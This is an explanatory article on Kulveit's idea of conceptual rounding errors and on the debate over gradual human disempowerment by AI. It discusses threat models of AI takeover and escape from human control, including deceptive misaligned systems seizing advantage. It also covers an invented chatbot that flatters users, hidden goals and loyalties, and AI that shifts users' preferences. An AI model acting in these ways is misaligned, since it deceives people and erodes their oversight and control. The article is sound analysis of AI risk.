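# Jan Kulveit's "Conceptual Rounding Errors" and the disputed readings of gradual disempowerment

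## The gradual disempowerment argument and how Kulveit says readers avoid it

Gradual disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them, without any coordinated seizure of power. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, and five co-authors set out the idea in a January 2025 paper. On 2 February he complained on the web forum LessWrong that readers kept avoiding the argument or mistaking it for one they already knew. Weeks later he published a second post, "Conceptual Rounding Errors", about the habit of treating a new idea as a familiar one that it only partly overlaps, which hides an important difference. Kulveit doesn't mention gradual disempowerment in the second post; the link between the habit and the paper comes from the first. People dispute whether critics who reduce the paper's argument to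 AI misalignment, or to a few humans gaining power, have misread it or answered it.

Most writing on catastrophic risk from AI deals with misuse or misalignment. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks or to seize power. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its developers or users didn't intend. Much technical safety research goes into single-single alignment, which is getting one AI system to reliably do what one person or developer wants. Success wouldn't determine which person or developer the system serves, so some writers worry separately about power concentration, in which a few people end up with most economic and political power while the rest lose theirs.

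*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts its scenario with misuse and with abrupt takeover, in which misaligned systems, perhaps after a period of deception, act suddenly to gain a decisive advantage. The gradual scenario requires no malicious actor and no jump in AI capabilities. Companies, governments and ordinary people hand work and decisions to AI because it does them better or more cheaply, and human influence declines as they do so. The paper concludes that getting each AI system to do what its designers want is therefore "not sufficient", and adds that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared in July 2025 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. By August 2026 there was enough similar work for a critique,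 *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), to treat gradual scenarios as a new class and examine this paper closely as one of two examples.

"Gradual Disempowerment" uses "alignment" for institutions as well as AI systems, to mean the degree to which something satisfies what humans want. This causes trouble later, because an economy can be "misaligned" in this sense even if no AI in it disobeys anyone.

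### The premises

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, though not always or justly, but that nothing in their nature guarantees they will. People keep these institutions in line partly by explicit means such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The authors put more weight on an implicit form of control, which is that institutions depend on human labour and thought and so cannot neglect people too badly without failing themselves. This control is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

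In the economy, the argument concerns wages, the main channel through which money reaches people. "Gradual Disempowerment" cites consumer spending at about 70% of US GDP, and a labour share of about 60% for more than a century. A shopper can count on finding coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas all gain by supplying it, and because the shopper has earned the money to buy it. Earlier machines kept this link between earning and spending because they took over narrow tasks like weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. A calculator still needed somebody who knew what to calculate. If AI can do that part too, wages stop being the main channel. Firms that insist on close human supervision lose to firms that don't. People also stop investing in skills that AI looks likely to take over, so AI takes over that work sooner.

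The GDP figures describe only the starting point. The argument depends on the assumption that AI will come to replace people in nearly everything, and anyone who rejects that assumption can reject the argument. Years of rising wages would not refute the prediction, either. In a simple model from the paper, wages rise while automation spreads and then collapse shortly before it is complete, which makes the prediction hard to check in time.

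The argument about culture is similar. Ideas and customs have always needed human minds to carry them. This limited the harm they could do, because a creed that ruined its believers tended to vanish with them. Once AI systems write, select and pass on much of what circulates, a creed could thrive without many living believers. "Gradual Disempowerment" gives an early example in "Sydney", the volatile personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their exchanges with Sydney, the posts ended up in training data, and models from other companies now take on a Sydney-like manner after a few lines of prompting. The paper says the harm was small. Sydney is also a weak example of culture spreading without humans, because people posted the exchanges and found them entertaining.

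The argument has two further premises. The first is that institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. The second is that institutions influence one another. A company that profits from replacing its staff can spend the profits on lobbying and on swaying public opinion, and friendlier laws and opinions then let it replace more staff. If the economy alone stopped needing people, voters might use the state to repair the damage. But the authors expect the economy, culture and the state to stop needing people over the same period, with each change reinforcing the others.

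"Gradual Disempowerment" describes two outcomes that differ in degree. In relative disempowerment, people may live well on dividends or a basic income but no longer make the decisions. The paper compares this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some respects produce more and have a wider reach than ever but remain marginal within the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run activity outbids people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people cannot meet their basic needs even though the economy looks rich on paper.

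The loss might be permanent because it would remove what used to limit bad regimes. Even the cruellest depended on people, who therefore kept some influence over them, and a system that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. Without that dependence, the limit would disappear. This is the paper's boldest step, because losing the old limit does not prove that nothing could replace it. "Gradual Disempowerment" says that the process "could plausibly" end in human extinction, which is weaker than a forecast.

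### A state that can do without its taxpayers

For example, a state that relies mainly on taxes on wages loses revenue when workers are ill, on strike or unable to read, so even an indifferent government has a reason to pay for clinics and schools. It also needs people to staff its offices and fight its wars, and it needs most of them to obey most laws without police enforcement. Kulveit and colleagues draw on historians and political scientists, including Charles Tilly, who trace public education and wider political rights partly to these needs.

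If AI did most of the work and the state taxed the profits instead, a decade of bad schooling would barely reduce its revenue, and a general strike would stop little production. Elections might go on as before, but a government that ignored the results would no longer risk its income. If AI also ran the ministries and the police, the government would not have to worry about officials refusing orders. This could happen without any official wanting it, and even if every AI system involved did exactly what its operator asked.

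The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which funds itself from oil or mineral income. One reader who replied to Kulveit's February post made the same comparison, arguing that a government that needs skilled labour will build schools and roads, while one with gold close to its ports can manage without them. The parallel is imperfect. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has stayed one, but Norwegians still work and pay tax, so Norway does not test the full scenario.

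Another reader asked why nothing like this has happened already, given how many people in modern economies neither work nor pay much tax. Somebody answered that workers and taxpayers care about the others, especially their own relatives. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because pensioners and children would then depend on the influence of workers, who also lose theirs in the paper's scenario.

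### Shell games and flinches

Kulveit wrote "Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches" after a year and a half of conversations about the risk. Like Kulveit, Zvi Mowshowitz had found it hard to explain. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he welcomed the gradual disempowerment paper and said he had been trying to make a version of the point for some time "with little success". Kulveit leaves aside people who doubt what AI can do and focuses on thoughtful people who readily discuss other existential risks from AI but, in his experience, avoid this one in a few recurring ways.

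Kulveit calls the first a shell game, a term he takes from an earlier post by the LessWrong writer TsviBT about proposals in which the hard part of alignment is always in some component other than the one being discussed. He reports that when people are told automation will weaken workers, they answer that the state will redistribute. When told that a state with other sources of revenue may lose interest in its citizens, they appeal to democratic institutions and cultural values. When cultural drift comes up, they return to economic or political remedies. He grants that each answer is reasonable on its own, but objects that each relies on an institution that the same change is weakening. He has encountered the pattern most often among specialists in one of the fields concerned.

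This is the best part of the post because it points to a gap in an answer, which the person answering can fill, and doesn't require guessing what anyone is thinking. Somebody who says that the state will redistribute wealth needs to explain why it would keep doing so once it no longer needs its citizens. An entrenched constitutional rule or public ownership of the AI companies might be such a reason. Either would have to withstand the pressures the paper describes, but a person who offered one would no longer be just shifting the problem elsewhere.

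The flinch is harder to identify. Kulveit describes attention slipping away without any stated disagreement, as when a researcher agrees with the economics, skips the consequences for the state and culture, and wants to discuss whether machines will ever outcompete people at massage. In another version, people round the argument off to a story they know. He gives two examples, neither of which is power concentration. Some listeners say he is describing a multipolar scenario, meaning a world of many competing AIs with none dominant. Others say he is retelling the account of influence-seeking patterns by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher.

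He adds in passing that the top comment on the paper's own LessWrong post is "a bit like that", though he says it is neither his only evidence nor his best. The comment was apparently by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who doubted that the danger would remain if misalignment were solved. Kulveit's co-authors disagreed about it. David Krueger, of the University of Montreal, regretted its warm reception, while David Duvenaud, of the University of Toronto, called it an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed. If Duvenaud is right, the comment is a poor example of flinching, because a reader who raises an objection the paper left open has engaged with it, whether or not the objection is sound.

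Kulveit says alignment researchers avoid the argument in their own way, by leaving the problem to future AI. They tell him that either aligned and very capable systems will solve it or humanity is doomed for other reasons. He concedes that better thinking may solve the problem, but questions whose AI will do that thinking. The researchers imagine a system that faithfully represents them, he says, whereas on the current path the most capable systems come from large companies or governments. By the time such systems exist, weaker AI will already have changed these institutions and made them less dependent on people. Kulveit accepts that a sudden jump in capability could cause a catastrophe first, and that his scenario matters most if that does not happen.

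Kulveit discusses incentives last. He argues that a researcher at a leading AI lab works for an institution whose founders worried about technical risk and planned accordingly, and which has little to gain from asking where everything leads if the technology works as intended. He points to "Machines of Loving Grace", in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, covers biology in detail but says of the economy mainly that the present arrangement will stop making sense and society will need to discuss it. Outside the labs, careers and grants follow established ways of thinking about AI risk, and Kulveit guesses that fewer than ten economists take the problem seriously. One commenter thought the economists mattered little, since academic economics hardly influences governments' AI policy. These incentives could explain why an argument gets little attention, but they have no bearing on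 whether it is sound.

Kulveit calls the post a subjective account that his co-authors have not endorsed, though some had noticed similar patterns. He ends by saying that he does not know what is really going on.

### What the commenters answered

Several readers thought they knew why people avoid the argument, and that the reason was more mundane. One told Kulveit to stop psychoanalysing people, saying that most of them hear a short summary, think it is wrong, and have no particular reason to trust the authors enough to read further. This reader had stopped after the executive summary, objecting that power would probably end up more concentrated than the paper supposes, that AI would advance faster, that aligning it to any goal would be hard, and that people do sometimes act against their local incentives. Kulveit replied that people ignore most arguments anyway, and that he had been describing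 what they do once they engage. He added that the patterns seemed particular to the sort of reader common on LessWrong.

The distinction is fair, but this reader seems to be disagreeing with the argument, openly and tentatively, rather than avoiding it. Two of the reasons, fast progress and the difficulty of alignment, are grounds for expecting a different disaster first. They don't address what happens if that disaster never comes. The point about incentives does respond directly to the paper's argument.

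A second explanation was lack of time. This commenter argued that people have far more to read than they have time for, and that most grand theories about AI and civilisation are bad, so a quick dismissal is sensible. The commenter thought that making the arguments 50% better would win few converts, whereas a recommendation from somebody prestigious might win many. Kulveit disagreed, saying that the introduction takes ten minutes and no great effort to read, and that he saw little room to make it clearer. The commenter answered that even ten minutes is a lot, and that they had not found the paper trivial after twenty or thirty, despite knowing its authors and much of the related work. This is a problem for Kulveit, because if a well-informed and friendly reader finds the paper easy to misread, some of the rounding off needs no psychological cause.

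The history of technology gives readers another innocent reason to doubt the argument. As one commenter pointed out, people have wrongly predicted mass redundancy before, and economists call the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work the lump of labour fallacy. A reader who knows the fallacy will think the paper commits it. The paper answers this objection with its point about calculators, but that comes some way after the summary.

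Some of the blurring comes from the paper's sympathisers. In a short post, *Consider Tabooing Gradual Disempowerment*, Greenblatt observed that people often use the phrase for any scenario in which humans lose power slowly, while the paper describes something much more specific. He worried that this loose usage makes agreement look wider than it is. A commenter on Kulveit's post objected to the word "gradual" because it suggests decades, when the process might take months or a few years.

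Kulveit also got some support. One commenter, who works on technical alignment, had not read the paper but had met similar arguments elsewhere and could not refute them. The commenter had plenty of ideas about alignment and none about this problem, and noticed an impulse to dismiss the problem and carry on with work that was going well. This is one person's report, but it is first-hand and fits what Kulveit says about both flinching and incentives. The commenter still judged it right to stay with alignment, which is consistent with taking gradual disempowerment seriously.

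The most consequential criticism of the paper was that the threat is too vague. On this view, people knowingly focus on other risks because those look more real and offer work that can start tomorrow. The commenter who made this criticism had enjoyed the paper but found its examples small and local, each illustrating one abstract point. They wanted a long, detailed trajectory, even if parts of it were arbitrary. For example, they wanted the claim that the state will cope to be answered with a description of the state in five years' time. Pessimists about single-single alignment had to provide this kind of detail when their abstract arguments failed to persuade, and they convinced the commenter of some parts but not others. Duvenaud has conceded part of the point, calling gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready" as a discipline than work on AI systems that turn on their makers. He has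 also described it as perhaps a subset or an extension of alignment, which is close to one of the disputed readings. However, every detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true. A commenter who had tried writing a detailed story put the chance of anything even roughly like it at 0.1%.

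## What a conceptual rounding error is, and when rounding is right

Kulveit published *Conceptual Rounding Errors* in late March 2025, less than two months after his complaint about readers of the gradual disempowerment paper. All of the essay's examples come from AI safety debates other than the one about gradual disempowerment.

Kulveit opens with a person excitedly explaining an insight to a friend, who replies that it is just another version of an old idea. If the two ideas only partly overlap, and the difference matters, the friend has made a conceptual rounding error. On LessWrong, the old idea tends to come from Paul Christiano or from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder. Kulveit grants that sometimes the new idea really is just a version of the old one.

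Kulveit explains the error as compression that goes too far. Nobody can keep every distinction in mind, and keeping two similar ideas separate takes effort, so people merge them. This is usually harmless, as when someone choosing where to have lunch thinks of a Southeast Asian fusion restaurant as a Thai place. Merging becomes an error when the lost detail mattered more than the effort saved, so the same simplification can be a mistake for a restaurant critic. Kulveit also suggests that brains constantly match new things to known patterns and sometimes discard whatever doesn't fit. He says he is "reasonably confident" in the basic mechanism, but offers no experiments to support it.

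### Four ideas about what could go wrong inside an AI

Kulveit's main example, which he calls possibly the worst case, is a group of four ideas that alignment researchers often treat as the same. Several of them involve optimizers, which are processes that search for the option that best meets some goal, as a chess program searches for winning moves.

- Mesa-optimizers are optimizers that arise inside an AI system during training, because the easiest way to solve a problem is often to find something that does its own searching. Researchers worry that such a component might have a different goal from the one its developers trained for.
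- Optimization demons are optimizers that arise in any changing system under strong optimization pressure. The system need not be an AI in training. Evolution, for example, produced animals that pursue aims of their own.
- Subagents are separate parts of one system that each behave somewhat like an agent, and whose aims may conflict.
- Inner alignment commonly means getting a trained system to actually pursue the goal its developers trained it on. Kulveit calls the term's meaning unclear, and would prefer it to cover any concern with aligning an AI's internal structure.

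Kulveit says that different ideas from this group have been in fashion at different times, and that people have rounded the others to whichever was popular. He thinks an AI could quite naturally have partly conflicting subagents, perhaps because it learned the conflicts from humans. In his view, calling such a system a mesa-optimizer makes it very hard to reason about, and so does calling a mesa-optimizer a set of conflicting subagents. He doesn't show how this happens, but an invented example can illustrate it.

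Suppose a chatbot has picked up two habits from human writing, frankness and a wish to please. It tells one user that a business plan will fail, then praises an equally bad plan from another user who seems anxious. A researcher who thinks of the chatbot as a mesa-optimizer will look for a single hidden goal behind both answers, and may decide that the goal is approval. The researcher would then expect the chatbot to flatter people whenever flattery wins approval, and would try to fix this by changing the goal. But if two habits are competing, there is no such goal to change, and the researcher would do better to study what brings out each habit. The opposite mistake, seeing only competing habits when a system has one stable hidden goal, could be more dangerous. Such a system might look inconsistent because it uses different means with different people, and the researcher might try to strengthen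 a good habit that isn't there.

Kulveit guesses that only a minority of alignment researchers have coherent versions of all these overlapping ideas. He then lists some shorter examples without explaining them:

- On LessWrong, almost any idea about representational alignment (how closely an AI's internal representations match people's) or convergent abstractions risks becoming "natural abstractions", the hypothesis that different minds studying the same world will arrive at similar concepts.
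- Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. People may confuse it with power-seeking, which is a kind of behaviour.
- Embedded agency concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about. Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on having a body, and work on situated agents emphasises their immediate surroundings.
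- Stories about recursive feedback loops become stories about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at a runaway pace.

One commenter found the examples unconvincing, having noticed something like the last one but none of the others. The commenter couldn't see in what sense anyone would round instrumental convergence to power-seeking, and asked for links. The request was fair because Kulveit quotes nobody making the mistake. The chatbot case above has the same weakness, since it shows how the error could do damage but not that anyone has made it.

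A commenter who does research in economics and management said that referees in those fields routinely ask "How is this new?" The question is sometimes justified, the commenter said, but at other times the referee has rounded off a new result. The commenter also told a story that John von Neumann dismissed John Nash's work on game theory as trivial, "just a fixed point theorem". Von Neumann was right about the method of proof, but his remark left out the range of the result, which covers games with many players and games in which one player's gain need not be another's loss. The anecdote makes the habit of rounding off plausible but doesn't show how common it is among people who write about AI.

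### Whether anyone can catch themselves doing it

Kulveit says thinking would be impossible without rounding, so he doesn't want people to stop. His main advice is that when a new idea feels like an old one, readers should ask what they might lose by treating the two as the same. He also suggests putting the differences into words, expanding a compressed idea back into its full form, and remembering edge cases where the two ideas predict different things. He has found drawing the ideas surprisingly effective too, because a picture often separates things that words run together. For the chatbot, the drawing might be a box with one goal in it beside a box with two arrows pointing in different directions.

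The commenter who doubted the examples also doubted the remedies, arguing that people who have rounded an idea off don't feel they have met anything new, so they will never start listing differences. The commenter suggested instead checking whether an idea that seems familiar really is the one you know, which is almost exactly Kulveit's main advice. The objection does count against his advice to put differences into words, since he recommends that for "new ideas".

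A more practical difficulty is that people recognise ideas all day long, mostly correctly, and can't stop to investigate each time. Another commenter suggested a narrower warning sign, a slight smugness at knowing that somebody's supposedly new idea is old. When this commenter notices the feeling, they suspect that they are rounding in order to feel superior. This is only one person's introspection, but readers can easily check for the same feeling in themselves.

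### Older names for similar mistakes

At the end of the post, Kulveit imagines a reader asking whether his idea is just a paraphrase of "bucket errors" or "fallacies of compression". He answers "Well, maybe" and jokingly suggests checking which distinctions the reader might be rounding away. He doesn't say what those distinctions are, so he has yet to show that his idea differs from the other two.

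The closest idea to a conceptual rounding error is a fallacy of compression. In *Fallacies of Compression*, Yudkowsky (2008) compares a person's beliefs to a map, which has to leave things out and so will sometimes show two things as one point. A small child has a single idea of "sound", while an adult can separate vibrations in the air from the experience of hearing them. People sometimes know about both things and confuse them because they share a name, but Yudkowsky considers it more dangerous not to know that there are two things. A detective who has filed every observation under "Carol" can easily question whether Carol has black hair, but needs more imagination to wonder whether there are two Carols.

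One of Kulveit's commenters thought that a fallacy of compression mainly applies when a person never realised there might be two concepts. In a rounding error, somebody has just presented the second concept and the listener treats it as the same as the first. Either way, the person ends up with one concept where there should be two. Kulveit's contribution is therefore fairly modest, since he describes one way of making a mistake that Yudkowsky had already identified. This way matters in arguments because someone else is there who can object.

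Bucket errors differ more clearly from conceptual rounding errors. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, introduced the term with a story about a child who wants to be a writer. A teacher tells her that she has misspelled "ocean", and she tearfully insists that she hasn't. LessWrong's short reference entry *Bucket Errors* explains that the child has lumped becoming a writer together with never making spelling mistakes. She can't accept that she misspelled a word without giving up her ambition, so she denies the mistake. Salamon suggests asking what would be bad about accepting the information, then treating each question separately.

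The child is protecting something, whereas a person can make a rounding error with nothing at stake, because the old idea comes to mind first. A bucket error, in Salamon's sense, also involves questions whose answers a person wrongly ties together, and these questions need not be similar, as with spelling and a career. The evidence for the two concepts is about equally thin. CFAR's *Bucket Errors*, a chapter of its handbook, says the idea has "no formal research behind it", though it has resonated with most of the organisation's alumni.

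The commenter who doubted the remedies proposed a third related idea, Yudkowsky's "cached thoughts". These are answers that people store, often after hearing them from somebody else, and repeat without working them out again. Yudkowsky's example is a man who remembered a neighbour's tip that the best way to remove a chimney is to knock out the bottom and let the rest drop. Years later he tried it, and it went badly. His mistake was failing to check the tip. It wasn't a rounding error, because he had understood it. The two mistakes often occur together, since a listener who mistakes a new argument for an old one can then give their stored reply to the old one. The commenter pointed out that an onlooker may find it hard to tell which mistake the listener is making.

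Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, uses the same metaphor for a different process in *When Ideas Round to False*. He describes how true ideas lose their conditions as they spread and become false. For example, antibiotics cure infections when doctors give short courses against particular bacteria and the benefits outweigh the risks. Without those conditions, the idea becomes "antibiotics cure infections", which helped to normalise long courses and use against viruses. The simple version is easier to pass on, so it can replace the original.

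Drexler's main example is his own proposal to use molecular machines to guide chemical reactions, much as enzymes do. The popular press turned this into tiny robots with fingers that stack atoms like toy bricks, which is chemically absurd. Chemists rejected the robots, and the original proposal lost its reputation too. Drexler points out that a US National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the actual analysis in 2006 and found that its arguments used accepted science. He has a stake in this account, as Kulveit does when he writes about readers of his own paper.

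In Drexler's cases the simplified idea is false, whereas in Kulveit's the familiar idea may be sound and the mistake is thinking the other person meant it. Kulveit's error also needs only one listener, while Drexler describes what happens over many retellings. Like Kulveit, Drexler tells readers to resist rounding novel proposals down to familiar categories. He adds that when thoughtful people reject an important idea, it is worth checking exactly what they rejected.

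### When lumping is the right thing to do

Several commenters defended rounding. One argued that it is useful because it lumps together ideas that seem importantly different only to their authors and supporters. If an idea is distinct, the commenter said, its author should define it precisely enough to show why it can't be rounded off. If it is too vague for that, rounding can't do much harm, because the idea had no clear boundaries.

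The first half of this is hard to dispute. A second commenter noted in reply that people have reasons to create redundant concepts. Two people may invent the same idea independently, become attached to their own names for it and exaggerate trivial differences, and a catchy new term can also help an academic's citation record. Rounding can also remove false precision. A third commenter gave the example of a scale that reads 12.527 grams but is accurate only to within a gram, so the extra digits mislead anyone who relies on them.

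The demand for precise definitions is more doubtful. The second commenter objected that people often grasp a meaning before they can state it, and that defining it too early may lose what they meant. Many useful concepts start as a list of examples and a guess about what the examples share. This seems right about new ideas, but it doesn't excuse vagueness forever. Someone who complains that readers have missed a difference should at least be able to give an example of it.

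Another commenter answered the defence of lumping with the history of scurvy, quoting BlueSci's *Forgotten Knowledge*. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice to all its ships on foreign service in 1799, and the disease almost disappeared. One naval hospital admitted 1,457 scurvy cases in 1780 and two between 1806 and 1810, according to *Like a Lemon to a Lime, a Lime to a Lemon*, an essay by the blog Slime Mold Time Mold. In 1860 the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes, mainly to buy from British plantations. People used "lemon" and "lime" loosely for citrus fruit, and many believed that acid cured scurvy. But fresh lime juice has about a quarter of the protective power of fresh lemon juice, and the navy's juice had stood in open tanks and passed through copper pipes. In animal experiments in 1918, samples of the navy's juice often had no effect. According to BlueSci,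 scurvy reappeared after the change.

The commenter warned that the story was very complicated and that the quoted summary might not be entirely accurate, but still thought that lumping concepts together had been a real obstacle. The caveat is needed because copper pipes and exposure to air would have weakened lemon juice too, so the choice of fruit explains only part of the failure. The navy also knew that limes were more acidic, and expected them to work better for that reason. Listing differences, as Kulveit recommends, would not have helped anyone with the wrong theory about which difference mattered. His advice about edge cases might have helped. The naval surgeon James Lind had already noted that vinegar and sulphuric acid did not cure scurvy, which is what one would expect if something other than acid was responsible for the cure.

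The case also shows that splitting a concept further isn't always useful. Slime Mold Time Mold point out that "lime" is still a poor category, covering at least a dozen fruits, many of them unrelated, with different amounts of vitamin C. A botanist could go on dividing them for years, but a ship's surgeon needs only the divisions that affect whether the crew falls ill.

Kulveit never gives a rule for telling a harmless reduction from an error, but his remarks about the harm rounding does and about differing predictions suggest that a reduction is an error only if what it drops changes a prediction or a remedy. This is an inference from the post, and he might not accept the word "only". Under this rule, the person looking for lunch would not be making an error, nor would somebody who treats Newton's and Leibniz's versions of calculus as one discovery. The researcher who calls a conflicted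 chatbot a mesa-optimizer would be, because that researcher expects the wrong behaviour and tries the wrong repair. An author who complains of rounding would have to name something that would turn out differently, and a reader who says that two ideas are the same would have to consider the proposed difference first. Yudkowsky similarly says that two things may prove to be one, but that understanding this means separating them before reuniting them.

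The rule may be too lenient, because people who merge two theories that never disagree might still lose a useful way of working. A commenter observed that mathematically equivalent framings of a problem can vary widely in how productive they are. The rule's results also depend on what people know at the time. A naval official who applied it in 1860 would have approved the limes, since the accepted theory predicted that they would work at least as well as lemons. Weak lime juice failed on polar expeditions, but ordinary voyages might not have revealed the mistake, because the juice was often good enough and steamships were shortening the time that sailors spent without fresh food.

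## Is gradual disempowerment just AI misalignment?

The top comment on the paper's LessWrong post, which Kulveit cited as a possible flinch, is the clearest statement of the view that gradual disempowerment is just misalignment. In it, Greenblatt doubted that the process was plausible if developers could align each AI system with their intentions with little loss of speed or capability. If the loss, which researchers call the alignment tax, is larger, developers may not bother. Greenblatt noted that alignment researchers Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy had made the same argument in reply to an earlier post. He also worried that he was misunderstanding the paper, which he hadn't read in detail.

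The argument is that if people dislike where things are heading and have AI that is both capable and loyal, they should be able to do something about it. Suppose AI runs most of a shipping company, and the company starts to neglect its owners. A shareholder asks her own AI whether anything is wrong. Because it does what she wants, it tells her and suggests a remedy. It then negotiates with the other shareholders' AIs, and together they replace the management. Voters can correct a government in the same way.

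This assumes people don't fall behind by acting on the advice. If the shareholders' reforms made the company slower than its rivals, they would learn from good advice only that they were about to lose. The argument therefore depends most on the strategy-stealing assumption, that people with aligned AI can copy any successful strategy and so keep roughly their share of influence. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano 2019) takes the name from game theory, where a proof about certain games shows that the first player could use any winning strategy the second player had. If a misaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources found a clever way to grow, the people holding the other 99% could have their own AIs do the same.

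Christiano allowed for some losses. People care about things other than long-term influence, so they might spend only a tenth of their resources on it while the misaligned AI spent everything. The AI could then end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%, but this would be a one-time loss. A commenter in the Greenblatt exchange extended the point to people who ignore their AI's advice. If only 1% of people listened, human control over the future might fall a hundredfold, but the listeners would keep their share and could help others to listen. That would not be total disempowerment, though many people would still call it a disaster.

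One objection to Christiano's post was that people may be unable to copy a strategy they can't understand. An AI that respects its user's immediate wishes may have to pass over a subtle plan that the user would reject, while a rival with no user to satisfy goes ahead with it.

### Whose AI it is

As in his February post, Kulveit asks who "we" are when somebody says that we will ask our AIs for advice. He expects the most important systems to be aligned to the interests of institutions rather than to the people nominally in charge. He calls such institutions superagents, meaning that a state or company acts on its own interests through the people in it. He thinks the person at the top often serves the institution more than they control it. A chief executive who told the company's AI to put the staff's welfare before profit might soon lose the job, and the AI would go on working for the company.

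Kulveit made the case most fully in comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought. He asked Davidson to specify whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it served the American state in general, he argued, officials would rubber-stamp its decisions and no human would have real power. If it served the president personally, the country would move from a republic towards a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist.

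Davidson asked why the people in office wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI aligned to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. The second question is harder for Kulveit. He would have to answer that institutions often reward something other than their formal goals, as when a police force rewards low crime figures, and that an AI serving the institution would learn what it rewards. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for re-examining a related assumption in the paper's framework, that institutions today are aligned with people well enough for mistakes to get corrected. If they are less aligned than the paper supposes, an AI that faithfully serves them would start from a worse position.

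A commenter on Mowshowitz's review of the paper applies the worry about "we" to AI developers, suggesting that they partly deceive themselves about how much control they have and whom the AI will serve. The commenter considers current technical plans necessary but insufficient. Someone replied that gradual disempowerment is exactly the sort of problem that corrigibility addresses. A corrigible AI lets the people responsible for it correct it or switch it off. Corrigibility would help if those people noticed the problem and were free to act, which Kulveit disputes.

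Duvenaud replied to Greenblatt that the question is how hard it is to coordinate. Millions of shareholders or voters may all want the same change and still fail to make it, because each gains little from acting alone. AI negotiators should make this easier, perhaps much easier. Krueger pointed out that even with AI negotiators, there is usually no clearly correct way to divide the gains from cooperation. Davidson, who thinks coordination would probably be fairly easy, suggested another difficulty. Before one country's AI could trust a promise from another country's AI, it might have to inspect all of that AI's code and training data for hidden loyalties, and the other country might refuse for fear of giving away its secrets.

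### Advice that people don't want

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, said he was unsure what he thought and argued both sides. For the optimistic side, he gave Greenblatt's argument that people don't want bad things to happen and will ask how to prevent them. He then argued the pessimistic side by proposing a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", according to which an AI built to satisfy people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack.

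The optimistic argument treats a bad outcome as proof that the AI wasn't aligned with its user, since an aligned one would have prevented it. Byrnes thinks this is a mistake, because a person's own preferences conflict. Somebody may want to be safe in twenty years but also want to avoid causing trouble today or questioning a cherished belief. An AI that respects the wish for a quiet life is following a preference even if its user ends up miserable or dead. When a choice has both a good and a bad effect, the AI can also change what the user seems to want by emphasising one or the other.

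Developers could build an AI that gives more weight to the preferences people would endorse on reflection. Byrnes's pessimistic side answered that the wisdom would then come from the developers, and that people who aren't yet wise would decide whether to build and use such a system. It added that the AI would be changing its users on purpose, so they would no longer be fully in control, and that the developers would need to get it right the first time. His optimistic side had answers to these points, including that unusually wise people might build the most powerful systems. Byrnes ended without choosing a side.

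Kulveit had similar thoughts before writing about what he calls the self-unalignment problem. He fears that an AI that keeps extrapolating from a person's conflicting values could end up almost anywhere, though he admits that current systems sometimes extrapolate values with surprisingly sane results. One commenter thought this mattered little for survival, because people could simply order AIs not to extrapolate to conclusions in which people get killed.

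Byrnes's argument is probably the best reply to Greenblatt, because it applies even if the AI works exactly as intended. But it doesn't show that disempowerment would follow. People already ignore good advice, but they also change their minds when things start to go badly. For the loss to be permanent, they would have to keep ignoring the advice until acting on it no longer helped.

### Krueger's two teams

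Krueger gave a simple model of why acting on good advice might not help. Two teams of humans and AIs compete, with humans in charge of both at the start. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives its AI the same instruction but also tells it to ensure that the team's humans stay in charge. The team with more power at the end of the week survives. Krueger predicts that team A survives, but with its humans no longer in charge. Team B is at a disadvantage because its AI has to reject any plan that puts its humans' position at risk.

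Greenblatt asked why both teams couldn't survive. Most competition doesn't destroy the loser within a week, and a team that falls slightly behind keeps most of its influence. He also thought that an aligned AI could gather power for team B in the same way as team A's AI, provided it let the humans eventually decide how to use the resources. Keeping the humans alive until then would use very few of those resources.

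Without the rule that only one team survives, the outcome depends on whether keeping humans in charge weakens team B once or repeatedly. Suppose, for illustration, that the teams start with equal power and keeping humans in charge reduces team B's power relative to team A's by 1%. If this happens once, team B stays at 99% of team A's power. If it happens every week, team B falls to about 59% after a year and 7% after five years. A small recurring loss could therefore do gradually what Krueger's rule does in a week.

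Whether human control is a lasting competitive disadvantage depends on what the humans do. If they approve every decision, they will slow their team down for as long as the competition lasts. If they set the final goals and otherwise leave the AI alone, they may hardly slow the team at all, but they need very good reasons to trust the AI. In his comments on Davidson's notes, Krueger said his "true objection" was that he expected extreme trade-offs between safety and performance, because the technical methods would be inadequate. People would then use misaligned systems even though they knew how to align AI, since competitors who used misaligned systems would otherwise beat them.

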